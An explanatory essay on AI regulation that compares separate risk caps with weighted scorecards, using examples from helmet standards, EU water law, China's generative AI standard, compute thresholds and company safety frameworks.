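# Capped performance standards and weighted scorecards in the regulation of AI systems

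## Two ways to turn many risk measurements into one decision

A capped performance standard and a weighted scorecard are two ways for a regulator to decide whether a product that can do harm in more than one way is safe enough. Under a capped standard, the regulator sets an upper limit, or cap, on each measured risk, and a product has to meet every cap. Under a weighted scorecard, the regulator multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a single limit. Regulators of vehicles, food and buildings have long experience with both.

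The problem is awkward for AI because one system can fail in several ways that have little to do with each other. A chatbot may tell a user how to make a poison, make more mistakes with one group of people than with another, or repeat private data from its training data. Testers can measure each of these by giving the system a large set of tasks and counting the failures, which gives them a list of failure rates. A regulator that has to allow or refuse the system needs a rule for turning that list into a yes or a no. The choice of rule determines whether the regulator allows a system that is very good in one respect and bad in another.

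### The two rules in formulas

Suppose a regulator measures n risks. Write r₁ for a system's result on the first risk, r₂ for its result on the second, and so on up to rₙ, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Under a capped standard each risk has its own cap, c₁ to cₙ, and the rule is:

> pass if rᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every i

Equivalently, the rule divides each result by its cap and passes the system if the largest ratio is no more than 1. The risk with the largest ratio therefore decides the outcome, and improving the results for other risks does not change it.

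In the United States, for example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires bicycle helmets to pass several separate tests, which its *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* summarises. When a tester drops the helmet on an anvil, the peak acceleration inside may not exceed 300 g. The straps may not stretch more than 30 millimetres under a falling weight. The rider must be able to see at least 105 degrees to either side, a minimum that works the same way as the two maximums. A helmet that fails any requirement breaks the law, however well it does on the others. The impact test does not average results across samples either. Testers chill some samples, heat others and soak others in water, and one reading above 300 g from any sample fails the helmet.

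A weighted score needs a weight for each risk, w₁ to wₙ, and one limit, L:

> pass if w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ ≤ L

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) describes the formula on the left-hand side as standard practice for the indices that international organisations publish to rank countries on competitiveness or sustainable development. The weights usually lie between zero and one and add up to one, so the score is a weighted average.

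### Two systems, two verdicts

The two methods can lead to very different verdicts, as a hypothetical example shows. The regulator measures three failure rates: how often a system gives dangerous instructions (capped at 2%), how unequal its error rates are between groups of people (capped at 5%), and how often it leaks private data (capped at 3%). The score gives each risk a weight of one third, and its limit is 3.0.

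| | Dangerous instructions | Unequal error rates | Leaked private data | Score (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or limit | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| System X | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.33 |

System X meets every cap, with each result at nine tenths of the limit. System Y gives dangerous instructions three times as often as the cap allows, so it fails the capped standard despite excellent results on the other two risks. Under the score, both systems pass and Y ranks as safer. Y is 4.2 points worse than X on dangerous instructions, but 4.0 points better on unequal error rates and 2.2 points better on leaks. The gains exceed the loss by 2.0 points, or 0.67 after dividing by three.

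A score can also be stricter than a set of caps. A third system that sat exactly on its caps, at 2, 5 and 3, would pass the capped standard but fail the score, because its average is 3.33.

Giving dangerous instructions more weight can make the score agree with the caps, but the agreement is fragile. With a weight of one half for dangerous instructions and a quarter for each of the other two risks, X scores 2.7 and passes, while Y scores 3.25 and fails. If Y's developer then cuts its rate of dangerous instructions from 6 percent to 5.5 percent and changes nothing else, Y's score falls to exactly 3.0 and it passes, even though that rate is still nearly three times the cap.

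With equal weights, a regulator could keep out every system above a cap by setting the limit at about 0.67. A system with no failures on the other two risks would then pass only if its rate of dangerous instructions were at most 2 percent. But X, which meets every cap, would score four and a half times the limit. A weighted sum can match the protection that the caps give on each risk only by rejecting many systems that the caps would accept.

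### Compensation

Y passes because a weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a good result on one risk makes up for a bad result on another. This happens however carefully the weights are chosen. Munda and Nardo prove that, in general, if a product gets one unit worse on one variable, the amount another variable must improve to keep the total the same equals the ratio of the two weights. With equal weights, a rise of one percentage point in dangerous instructions is offset by a fall of one percentage point in leaked data. This holds everywhere on the scale, so a rise from 8 percent to 9 takes no more to offset than a rise from 1 percent to 2.

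A weight in such a sum is therefore an exchange rate and not a direct measure of importance, although people who build scorecards commonly choose weights as if it were. Exchange rates depend on units, as Munda and Nardo show with a sustainability index in which a country can offset one percentage point fewer protected species with 100 million euros more of national income. If the index used income per head instead, the weight on income would have to change even though nobody valued wildlife differently. In the AI example, if testers report dangerous instructions per thousand requests instead of per hundred and the regulator keeps the same weights, X scores 8.4 and Y 20.3, which reverses the ranking although neither system has changed. A careful regulator would cut the weight on dangerous instructions to a tenth at the same time, which would restore the old ranking. A cap is easier to convert,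 since 2 per hundred and 20 per thousand are visibly the same limit.

Whether compensation is a fault depends on what the numbers measure. Offsetting one risk against another seems reasonable for some pairs, such as two failures that cause the same kind of loss to the same people. It looks absurd for others, as in Munda and Nardo's example of an environmental index in which clean air makes up for a loss of drinking water.

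Medical schools have dealt with this problem for years. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students complete a series of simulated clinical tasks, called stations, and examiners usually add up the station marks. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, point out that a candidate can in principle fail most of the stations and still reach the overall pass mark by doing very well on the rest. Many institutions therefore also require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations, for example 11 out of 16, which is a hybrid of the two designs. The clinical skills part of the American medical licensing examination, as Homer and Russell describe it, scored candidates in three separate domains and required a pass in each. This works like a capped standard, except that it sets minimums where a risk regulator would set maximums.

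### Prescriptive, performance and management-based rules

People often confuse the choice between caps and scores with an older debate about what a rule should regulate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

A prescriptive standard intervenes at the acting stage by stating which design, material or procedure a firm must use. Coglianese and Lazer call such standards "technology-based". For example, according to CPSC's *Bicycle Requirements Business Guidance*, an ordinary bicycle sold in the United States must have a colourless reflector at the front and a red one at the rear. A manufacturer must fit these reflectors even if it has a better way of making cyclists visible at night.

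A performance standard intervenes at the output by setting the result and leaving the means to the firm. The helmet rules, for example, limit the acceleration inside the helmet but don't prescribe materials for the shell or padding.

Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. It requires a firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and document what it does, but does not set a required result. British food businesses, for example, must have a written safety system. *Food safety management systems for businesses*, a UK government guide, lists their duties as finding hazards, identifying the points in the work where they can be controlled, setting limits for those points, monitoring them, correcting failures and keeping records. American rules for meat and poultry plants follow the same scheme, and Coglianese and Lazer note that firms there choose their own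 limits.

The distinctions between these types are not sharp. In 1988 a US court remarked that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring that the vehicle have lights (quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University). One rulebook can also contain several types. The bicycle regulation that prescribes the colour of reflectors also requires that a bicycle with only hand brakes stop within 15 feet from 15 miles per hour, but does not prescribe how. American juice makers must write a hazard plan, which is a management-based duty, and their process must also cut the germs of concern by a factor of 100,000, which FDA's *Juice HACCP Regulator Training* calls the "5-log reduction performance standard".

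Caps and weighted scores are both performance standards. Each limits measured results, and to meet those limits the developer of an AI system may retrain it, filter its answers or restrict who can use it. A regulator has to choose between the two designs only after deciding to judge results and finding more than one result to judge. Arguments for performance standards in general, such as that they let firms find the cheapest remedy, and arguments against prescriptive rules therefore support both designs equally and don't help a regulator choose between them.

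Neither design can act on a risk that nobody measures. The law professor Cary Coglianese gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). American regulators at first required only that medicine containers be hard for children to open. The containers were hard for adults to open too, and many adults left them open, which made poisoning more likely. The later rule also tests whether adults can open the package. According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85 percent of the children in a test must fail to open it in the first five minutes, and at least 80 percent over the whole test, but an adult must find it relatively easy to open. Regulators had to notice that adults' difficulty wasn't being measured before they could choose whether to cap it separately or add it to a score.

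### What a training-compute threshold decides

The best-known numerical threshold in AI regulation is for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶. When a model crosses such a threshold, its provider has to notify the authorities, test the model and deal with the risks it finds. The threshold is neither a cap nor a score, because crossing it does not mean that the model has failed a standard or determine whether it is safe enough.

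In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute only as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, and use more precise measurements to decide which safety measures a model needs. Compute is easy to calculate, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it is a crude measure of danger. More compute tends to improve a model's ability to predict text, better prediction tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, but each of these links is loose.

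*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit on risk itself is a cap, so an aircraft design that exceeds it is unacceptable, whatever its other merits. Koessler and colleagues would like AI regulation to have such limits eventually, but they consider present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

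Compute is also becoming a worse filter. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now gain much of a model's ability from later phases and from methods such as distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, and the usual ways of counting compute often leave this work out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above the European line by the end of 2028. A higher line can miss models that matter. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably fewer. A LessWrong forum post,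 *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

Some developers have begun to discuss using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models to an agreed degree. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and refuse harmful requests. Loss, like compute, tracks a model's general strength,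 and regulators and laboratories can use it to decide when to examine a model more closely. But a model with low loss may leak private data often or hardly ever, so somebody has to measure leakage separately and decide how much is too much.

### Forms of gaming

Performance standards let a firm choose how to meet them, and a firm can use that freedom to improve the measurement instead of the product. Gaming is any improvement in the measured result without a matching improvement in what the rule is meant to protect. It is always possible because regulators can rarely measure the harm itself. Coglianese describes performance-based rules as aimed at "a specific contributor or causal pathway" to a problem, and a firm may be able to change the contributor without reducing the problem.

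Four forms of gaming matter for caps and scores. *Substitution* is improving the metric that is cheapest to improve and neglecting those that cost more. *Bunching* occurs when products cluster just inside a limit because firms gain nothing from doing better. *Mixing* is combining two systems that each fail a rule so that their average passes, for instance by sending half of all requests to each. *Test-specific tuning* makes a product do well under test conditions but not in use. The comparison between caps and scores will depend largely on how much each design encourages gaming and how easily a regulator can detect it.

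## The case for a separate cap on each risk

The main argument for separate caps has three premises. Some harms are serious enough that a good result on another risk should not make up for them. The people who suffer one harm are often not the people who gain when another becomes rarer. Anyone who has the test result can check it against the cap, which makes the rule easy to enforce. If these premises hold, a regulator should reject a chatbot that explains how to make a poison more often than the cap allows, however well it protects private data.

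If the first premise were literally true and nothing could make up for a harm, the only defensible cap would be zero, and regulators would have to ban most useful products. Even the American limit on catastrophic aircraft failures allows for some crashes, because people want to fly. Koessler and colleagues say that choosing such a limit involves considering the benefits of the activity, the cost of making it safer and the uncertainty about both. A capped standard therefore still involves trade-offs, but the regulator makes them once, when it sets the cap, and a developer cannot reopen them later by pointing to good results elsewhere.

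This weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to conclude that its strengths outweigh its faults, and Koessler and colleagues argue for fixed limits partly because they protect against such motivated reasoning. But fixed limits are rigid. If the cap on leaked data is 3 percent, a regulator applying it strictly must refuse a medical system that leaks 3.1 percent of the time, even if it would save many lives. British nuclear regulators allow more flexibility by setting two thresholds. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

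The second premise resembles John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism adds up gains and losses across people as if they all belonged to one person. Someone poisoned with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot, and gets nothing from its good record on privacy. But the premise is weaker when the same people face every risk. If each user has a small chance of bad advice and a small chance of a data leak, most users might sensibly prefer the system with the lowest total risk.

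The case for caps is therefore strongest for harms to outsiders or to especially vulnerable groups. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter risk limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. But applying the premise consistently would require many more caps. A system with an overall error rate of 5 percent can have a rate of 20 percent for a small minority, and protecting that minority requires a separate cap on its error rate.

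### Rivers and "one out, all out"

The third premise, that breaches are easy to see and enforce against, has long been tested in European waters. The European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000 requires surface waters to meet ecological and chemical standards, and groundwater to meet standards for quantity and chemistry (European Environmental Bureau [EEB], 2023). Under a rule officials call "one out, all out", a body of water that misses any one of its standards is not in good status.

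Ecological status consists of several measurements, including those of algae, plants, invertebrates, fish, nutrients, oxygen and particular pollutants. The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000) defines high, good and moderate status separately for each. For the small animals on the bed of an estuary, for example, "good" means that diversity and abundance are slightly outside the range for undisturbed water and most of the sensitive species groups are present. At "moderate", many of the sensitive groups are missing. Artificial and heavily modified waters have to meet a lower standard.

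These definitions suggest why the drafters would not let one measurement make up for another. For a lake to be good, its oxygen, temperature and nutrients must stay within ranges that keep the ecosystem working and allow the plants and animals to reach their own required values. Because the biology depends on the chemistry, the fish in a well-stocked lake with far too much phosphate may simply not have suffered yet. Janina Gray of WildFish, a British campaign group, defends the rule as a "vital safeguard" against declaring rivers healthy when they are not.

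In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a fall of one class in any single element counts as deterioration, which governments must prevent, even if a river's overall class stays the same. Without this rule, a river that already failed on one element might have been allowed to get worse on the others.

The results have been poor. The European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters* reports that 39.6 percent of the EU's surface waters were in good or high ecological status in 2021. The share was 42.4 percent in the previous round, or 40.5 percent without two countries missing from the later data, so it has hardly changed. In England, the figure for rivers is 14 percent.

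Critics say the rule hides progress. A review of the English and Welsh system led by the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (UKCEH, 2025) reports that the variety of invertebrates, plants, fish and algae in rivers has grown over recent decades while the share of waters in good status has not. Andrew Johnson, who led the review, estimates that over 54 percent of English rivers would reach good status under an audit of biodiversity. He also argues that the present system directs money towards cutting phosphate when tackling certain metals might do more for wildlife. ADA, which represents British drainage authorities, makes a similar complaint in *Water Framework Directive* about effort spent on indicators that matter little or that nobody can realistically fix.

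The audit would change what inspectors measure as well as how they combine the results, so the gap between 14 and 54 percent does not show how much damage "one out, all out" does. Johnson himself says a like-for-like comparison is difficult. The reviewers also envisage keeping standards for chemical quality and human health alongside the audit, so they are not asking for an average in which clean water makes up for missing fish. They complain that phosphate has the wrong limit or gets too much attention, and a score that weighted phosphate heavily would have the same fault.

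The complaint that an overall verdict hides progress is fair, since a river that goes from five failures to one gets the same verdict as before. But this is easy to fix. The Wildlife Trusts' *Is it a Happy Birthday for the Water Framework Directive?* proposes reporting the underlying elements more clearly without changing the assessment. An AI regulator could likewise publish the result for every cap beside the overall verdict. Unlike a river authority, it can also keep a failing system off the market until the developer fixes the fault.

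On enforcement, the river evidence supports only half of the third premise. The rule makes a breach visible and shows which element caused it, but UKCEH considers it highly likely that the UK will miss its 2027 deadline for good status in all surface waters. Gray blames this on the failure to enforce the law. With a cap, officials can see that something is wrong, but they still need the money and the will to act.

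Air-quality law uses separate limits too, with some tolerance for brief breaches. The United States has national standards for six common pollutants, and a city with too much ozone fails the ozone standard no matter how little lead is in its air. The current European limit for nitrogen dioxide allows a site to exceed 200 micrograms per cubic metre for up to 18 hours a year.

### Pass rates in China's AI standard

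China has already written numerical limits for AI into a national standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The catalogue page *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the standard as recommended, but the drafters meant it to support the official registration of AI services that can shape public opinion.

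The main text contains two important numbers. A provider may not use training data from a source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". And at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 listed types of risk, which range from inciting subversion of the state to gender discrimination and breaches of privacy. An appendix of reference methods tells assessors how to test the 90 percent requirement and adds further pass rates:

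| What assessors test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that invite harmful content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
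| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Most of this works as a capped standard, because for nearly every item the assessor has to find all the expected results or mark the item as non-compliant. The last two rows also show how one limit can make up for a weakness in another. A model that refused every question would produce no harmful content, but it would fail the test of questions it should answer.

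The 90 percent requirement, by contrast, pools all 31 risks into one rate. Assessors draw their questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which must include at least 50 on each type of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 on each of the other types. Suppose a bank of 2,000 has only the minimum 50 questions each on terrorism, ethnic hatred, ethnic discrimination and gender discrimination. A model could answer all 200 of them harmfully, answer the other 1,800 well and average 90 percent, which is a pass. If the bank had only 20 questions on each of the commercial and personal harms, the model could instead fail every question on ten of those harms and get the same average score.

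The pooled rate is in effect a weighted score, with each risk weighted by its number of questions. If the drafters wanted to stop a good result on gender discrimination from offsetting a bad one on terrorism, or the reverse, they would need a separate cap for each. But a sample of 1,000 questions gives only about 32 per risk, so one bad answer would move a result by about three percentage points. Separate caps for all 31 risks would need much larger tests.

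Enforcement is uncertain here too. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank that translated the standard, thinks fierce competition among Chinese AI companies makes it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures.

### Finding a number that a regulator can defend

A minimum score of 90 percent lets a model answer up to one in ten test questions badly, and it doesn't measure how much harm would follow. The same objection applies to any cap on a test score, so whoever sets a cap at 2 percent has to explain why it isn't 1 or 4.

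Koessler and colleagues propose using limits on risk to help set limits on capabilities. A regulator or company would first set a risk threshold, for instance that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Analysts would then study how particular capabilities lead to such damage and look for the point at which a system becomes too capable. That point becomes a capability threshold, which testers can check more reliably than they can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold but not determine it, partly because a strict limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk threshold, since it involves value judgements about how much danger society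 should accept.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry this out. They express the harm from each kind of attack as a product:

> expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all kinds of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost 4 million dollars each, for a total of 100 billion dollars. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts a year if anyone could use it, and that 60 percent of these would succeed, adding 12 billion dollars a year.

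Damage from ten kinds of cyberattack totals 67.9 billion dollars a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with the 1 billion dollars of damage that California's AI safety law uses to define a catastrophic risk, although the law's figure applies to a single incident rather than a full year. To bring the yearly total below 1 billion dollars, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them.

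Anterola and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, and most of the inputs are their own assumptions. The calculation is based on an estimate that cybercrime causes 500 billion dollars in losses worldwide each year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 100 billion to 1 trillion. The model also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Their firmest conclusion is that losses from the public release of such a model exceed 1 billion dollars across that whole range.

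A more awkward problem is that 49.9 billion of the 67.9 billion dollars comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware attacks on small firms. A model that could not complete a sophisticated attack would still score that much. The harm estimate is therefore little help in deciding how good at sophisticated attacks a model may become. Anterola and colleagues instead set their lowest threshold at the point where a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. They argue that this is a natural place to draw a line because no model had done so before 2026.

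For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible number. Researchers can check estimates about cybercrime against records of attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check any of the three terms in the formula this way. The available tests mostly measure knowledge, while the main obstacles to making a weapon are obtaining, preparing and spreading the materials. In Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people plan such work, Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so chance could explain the differences.

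The case for caps has a serious difficulty. The claim that a harm should not be offset is most convincing for mass killing, but regulators have the least evidence for setting a cap on that harm.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In the meantime, AI companies choose their own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compare those of three leading developers, as they stood in the first half of 2026:

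| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher level for expert teams | Progress at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Progress substantially faster than in the past |
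| OpenAI | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful weaknesses; a higher level for the most advanced attacks | Meaningful help to novices with known threats; a higher level for new ones | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. AI gains an extra year of progress if it advances at twice its normal rate for a year, or at five times that rate for three months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose fivefold progress over at least three months as a minimum that all three companies could accept. They calculate that Mythos Preview represented progress at 2.66 times the earlier trend, well below the proposed minimum.

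The gap on cyberattacks had practical effects. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" risk under its policy, added safeguards and restricted some uses to vetted customers. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold that would have required Anthropic to take precautions. An earlier version of the policy had named cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off setting a limit, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

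Even where a threshold exists, vague wording can make it hard to apply. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, on a literal reading, many models already gave the kind of "significant help" described in its upper biological threshold. It considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. A breach is easy to see when a policy fixes the test, the computing budget and the numerical limit, but a word such as "significant" leaves the company to decide whether it has crossed its own threshold.

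These arguments support taking the decision away from companies more than they count against caps. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework but sets no common minimum, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on third-party limits that would halt development or release as soon as a model crossed them. Between 51 and 78 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such limits would be effective. Support for reporting safety incidents was higher, at 70 to 91 percent. The main difficulty is securing the competent regulators and good execution that the survey assumed.

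### Systems that pass every cap and are still dangerous

A regulator can set every cap sensibly and still allow too much risk in total. Suppose an AI system could cause ten unrelated kinds of disaster, and the regulator caps the chance of each at one in 1,000 per year. A system just under all ten caps has nearly a one in 100 chance of causing at least one disaster each year. This problem exists even if nobody games the rule, but bunching, which food makers have practised with labelling thresholds, makes such systems more likely, and mixing can too.

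Where harms share a unit, the regulator can also cap their sum. Anterola and colleagues do this for dollar losses from ten kinds of cyberattack. A smaller loss from one kind of attack can then offset a larger loss from another, but only because both are financial losses of much the same kind. They measure the harm from biological attacks separately, in casualties.

Where harms have no common unit, the regulator can instead tighten each cap, for example to one in 10,000, which brings the total back to about one in 1,000. Supporters of scores point out that dividing up the total like this comes close to choosing weights. Tighter caps also make testing harder, because testers need far more trials to measure a rarer event.

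### When sound systems fail

The last objection is that test results vary by chance, and under a capped standard one unlucky result is enough to fail a system. Suppose a regulator runs ten independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound system 5 percent of the time. The chance of passing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so about 40 percent of sound systems fail. With 31 such tests, one for each risk on the Chinese list, about 80 percent would fail.

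The calculation holds only if the tests are independent. If the same systems tend to fail several tests by chance, fewer systems fail overall, and if all ten tests always give the same result, the figure falls to 5 percent. Tests of one model on related risks probably overlap to some extent, so 40 percent may be too high for them. The same arithmetic applies to rivers that biologists judge on a dozen measurements, and some of the rivers that fail are probably in good condition.

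An error rate of 5 percent per test may even be optimistic. A model that would refuse 96 percent of all the questions it should refuse is one point above the 95 percent that the Chinese appendix requires. If it were tested on a random sample of 300 of those questions, it would still fail about 15 percent of the time.

With ten independent tests, the regulator has to lower each test's rate of false failures to about 0.5 percent to keep the overall rate at 5 percent. One way is to add a confidence margin, so that a system fails only when there is strong evidence that it exceeds the cap. A margin can also make passing harder. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes requiring systems in safety-critical uses to pass every test even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error.

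The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the cap on dangerous instructions is 2 percent and testers ask 1,000 questions. A sound system has a true rate of 1.5 percent and an unsound one has a true rate of 3 percent:

| Rule | Dangerous answers allowed | Sound system fails | Unsound system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 20 | 8% | 3% |
| Margin in the developer's favour | 28 | About 0.1% | 40% |
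| Margin in the public's favour | 12 | 73% | Under 0.1% |

A margin in the developer's favour nearly eliminates false failures, but it passes two in five systems whose risk is 50% above the cap. A margin against the developer keeps those systems out but also rejects most of the sound ones. A regulator might accept those rejections to prevent irreversible harm, but probably should not accept them to prevent a leak that a company can repair and compensate for.

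More testing reduces both errors. With 10,000 questions and a margin in the public's favour, the sound system fails less than 2 percent of the time and the unsound one almost never passes. Ten such tests would still fail about 15 percent of sound systems, and they would take 100,000 questions, which is expensive when experts have to judge the answers. Developers can also protect themselves by aiming far below every cap, but that may make their systems less useful.

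Margins do not help with every kind of test. Anterola and colleagues treat their cyber threshold as crossed only when the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero. With their method, this happens whenever the model completes the simulated attack even once, so the margin has no effect. The greater danger is that testers will miss a model that has crossed the threshold. A model that can complete the attack one time in twenty will fail all of ten attempts about 60 percent of the time.

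Retesting takes less work than enlarging every test, because only the systems that fail need a second test. If each failed test gets one independent repeat, a sound system must fail both times to be rejected, and its chance of failing falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent per test. Over ten tests, about 2.5 percent of sound systems fail instead of 40 percent.

Retests also give unsound systems more chances to pass. A system that passes a test 10 percent of the time would pass 19 percent of the time with one repeat, and 65 percent of the time with ten attempts. Retests do not help if the test itself is faulty. For example, graders who mistake harmless chemistry for instructions for a weapon will make the same mistake again. A regulator that allows retests therefore has to limit their number, use new questions each time and count the earlier failures when it judges the final result.

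## The case for a weighted score

The main argument for a weighted score is that the public cares about the total harm a system does. A score limits that total directly, provided the weights reflect how bad each harm is, while ten separate caps limit it only loosely. A score also reduces the problem of false failures, because the regulator compares one number with one limit. The regulator can hold the chance of rejecting a sound system at 5 percent whether it measures ten risks or 31, since lucky results on some tests tend to balance unlucky ones on others.

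### When reducing one risk raises another

Many safety measures have side effects. A filter meant to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice will also block some harmless questions, so people who need an answer may not get one. Suppose the filter has three settings, with the following results per 10,000 questions. The last column counts each dangerous answer as 20 wrongful refusals.

| Filter | Dangerous answers | Legitimate questions refused | Weighted total |
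|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 100 | 900 |
| Medium | 20 | 200 | 600 |
| Strict | 15 | 900 | 1,200 |

If the regulator caps dangerous answers at 18, the developer has to use the strict filter. Compared with the medium filter, it prevents five more dangerous answers but refuses 700 more legitimate questions, so on these weights the cap doubles the total harm. A cap of 20 would allow both filters and give the developer no reason to prefer either. Under the weighted score, the medium filter ranks best.

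That result depends on the weight. The strict filter is the better choice if one dangerous answer is worse than 140 wrongful refusals. This is plausible if the answer could kill someone, but much less plausible if it is slightly outdated advice about a cold. A regulator that sets a cap at 18 instead of 20 makes the same judgement without having to state the weight.

### Cutting harm where it is cheapest

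The economic argument is that firms differ in what it costs them to reduce each risk, and a score lets each firm start with the risk that is cheapest for it to reduce. If two factories each emit 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 100 tonnes of dust a year, the regulator could cap each pollutant at 60 tonnes per factory. Alternatively, it could give both pollutants a weight of one and limit each factory's total to 120 tonnes.

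| | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting a tonne of sulphur dioxide | $100 | $500 | |
| Cost of cutting a tonne of dust | $400 | $200 | |
| Total cost under the caps | $20,000 | $28,000 | $48,000 |
| Total cost under the score | $8,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |

Under the caps, each firm has to cut 40 tonnes of each pollutant. Under the score, A cuts 80 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and B cuts 80 tonnes of dust. Together they emit 120 tonnes of each pollutant, the same as under the caps, at half the cost.

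The size of the saving depends on the numbers and would probably be smaller in practice, since the last tonnes usually cost more to remove than the first. But this score can never cost a firm more than the caps would, because any factory that meets both caps also has a total of 120 tonnes or less.

The argument for a weighted score holds only if units of harm are exchangeable at the chosen weights. If dust and sulphur dioxide have equal weights, for example, replacing a tonne of one with a tonne of the other must leave total harm unchanged, wherever the pollution falls and whoever breathes it.

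Suppose a tonne of dust in fact does three times as much harm as a tonne of sulphur dioxide, and firm B has the same costs as A, as firms with the same technology often would. Both firms then cut sulphur dioxide and leave their dust alone. The total harm is equal to that of 640 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, compared with 480 under the caps. The regulator can correct this by giving dust a weight of three and raising each factory's limit to 240, the new weighted sum of the two caps. Total harm then cannot exceed 480, and at the costs in the table the firms would still save about 40 percent.

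Better weights do not solve the problem of where pollution occurs. In the original example, people living near A still breathe the dust from 100 tonnes of emissions, which the caps would have cut to 60. If cleaner air near B should not be allowed to offset their loss, as supporters of caps argue, the saving depends on harming them. Carbon dioxide does not raise this problem because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. This is one reason fleet averages for cars are easier to defend than an average of local pollutants.

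AI regulators would usually find the condition hard to meet unless both risks are financial losses. For example, there is no agreement on how large a drop in data leaks would make up for an AI system giving out more instructions for making poison.

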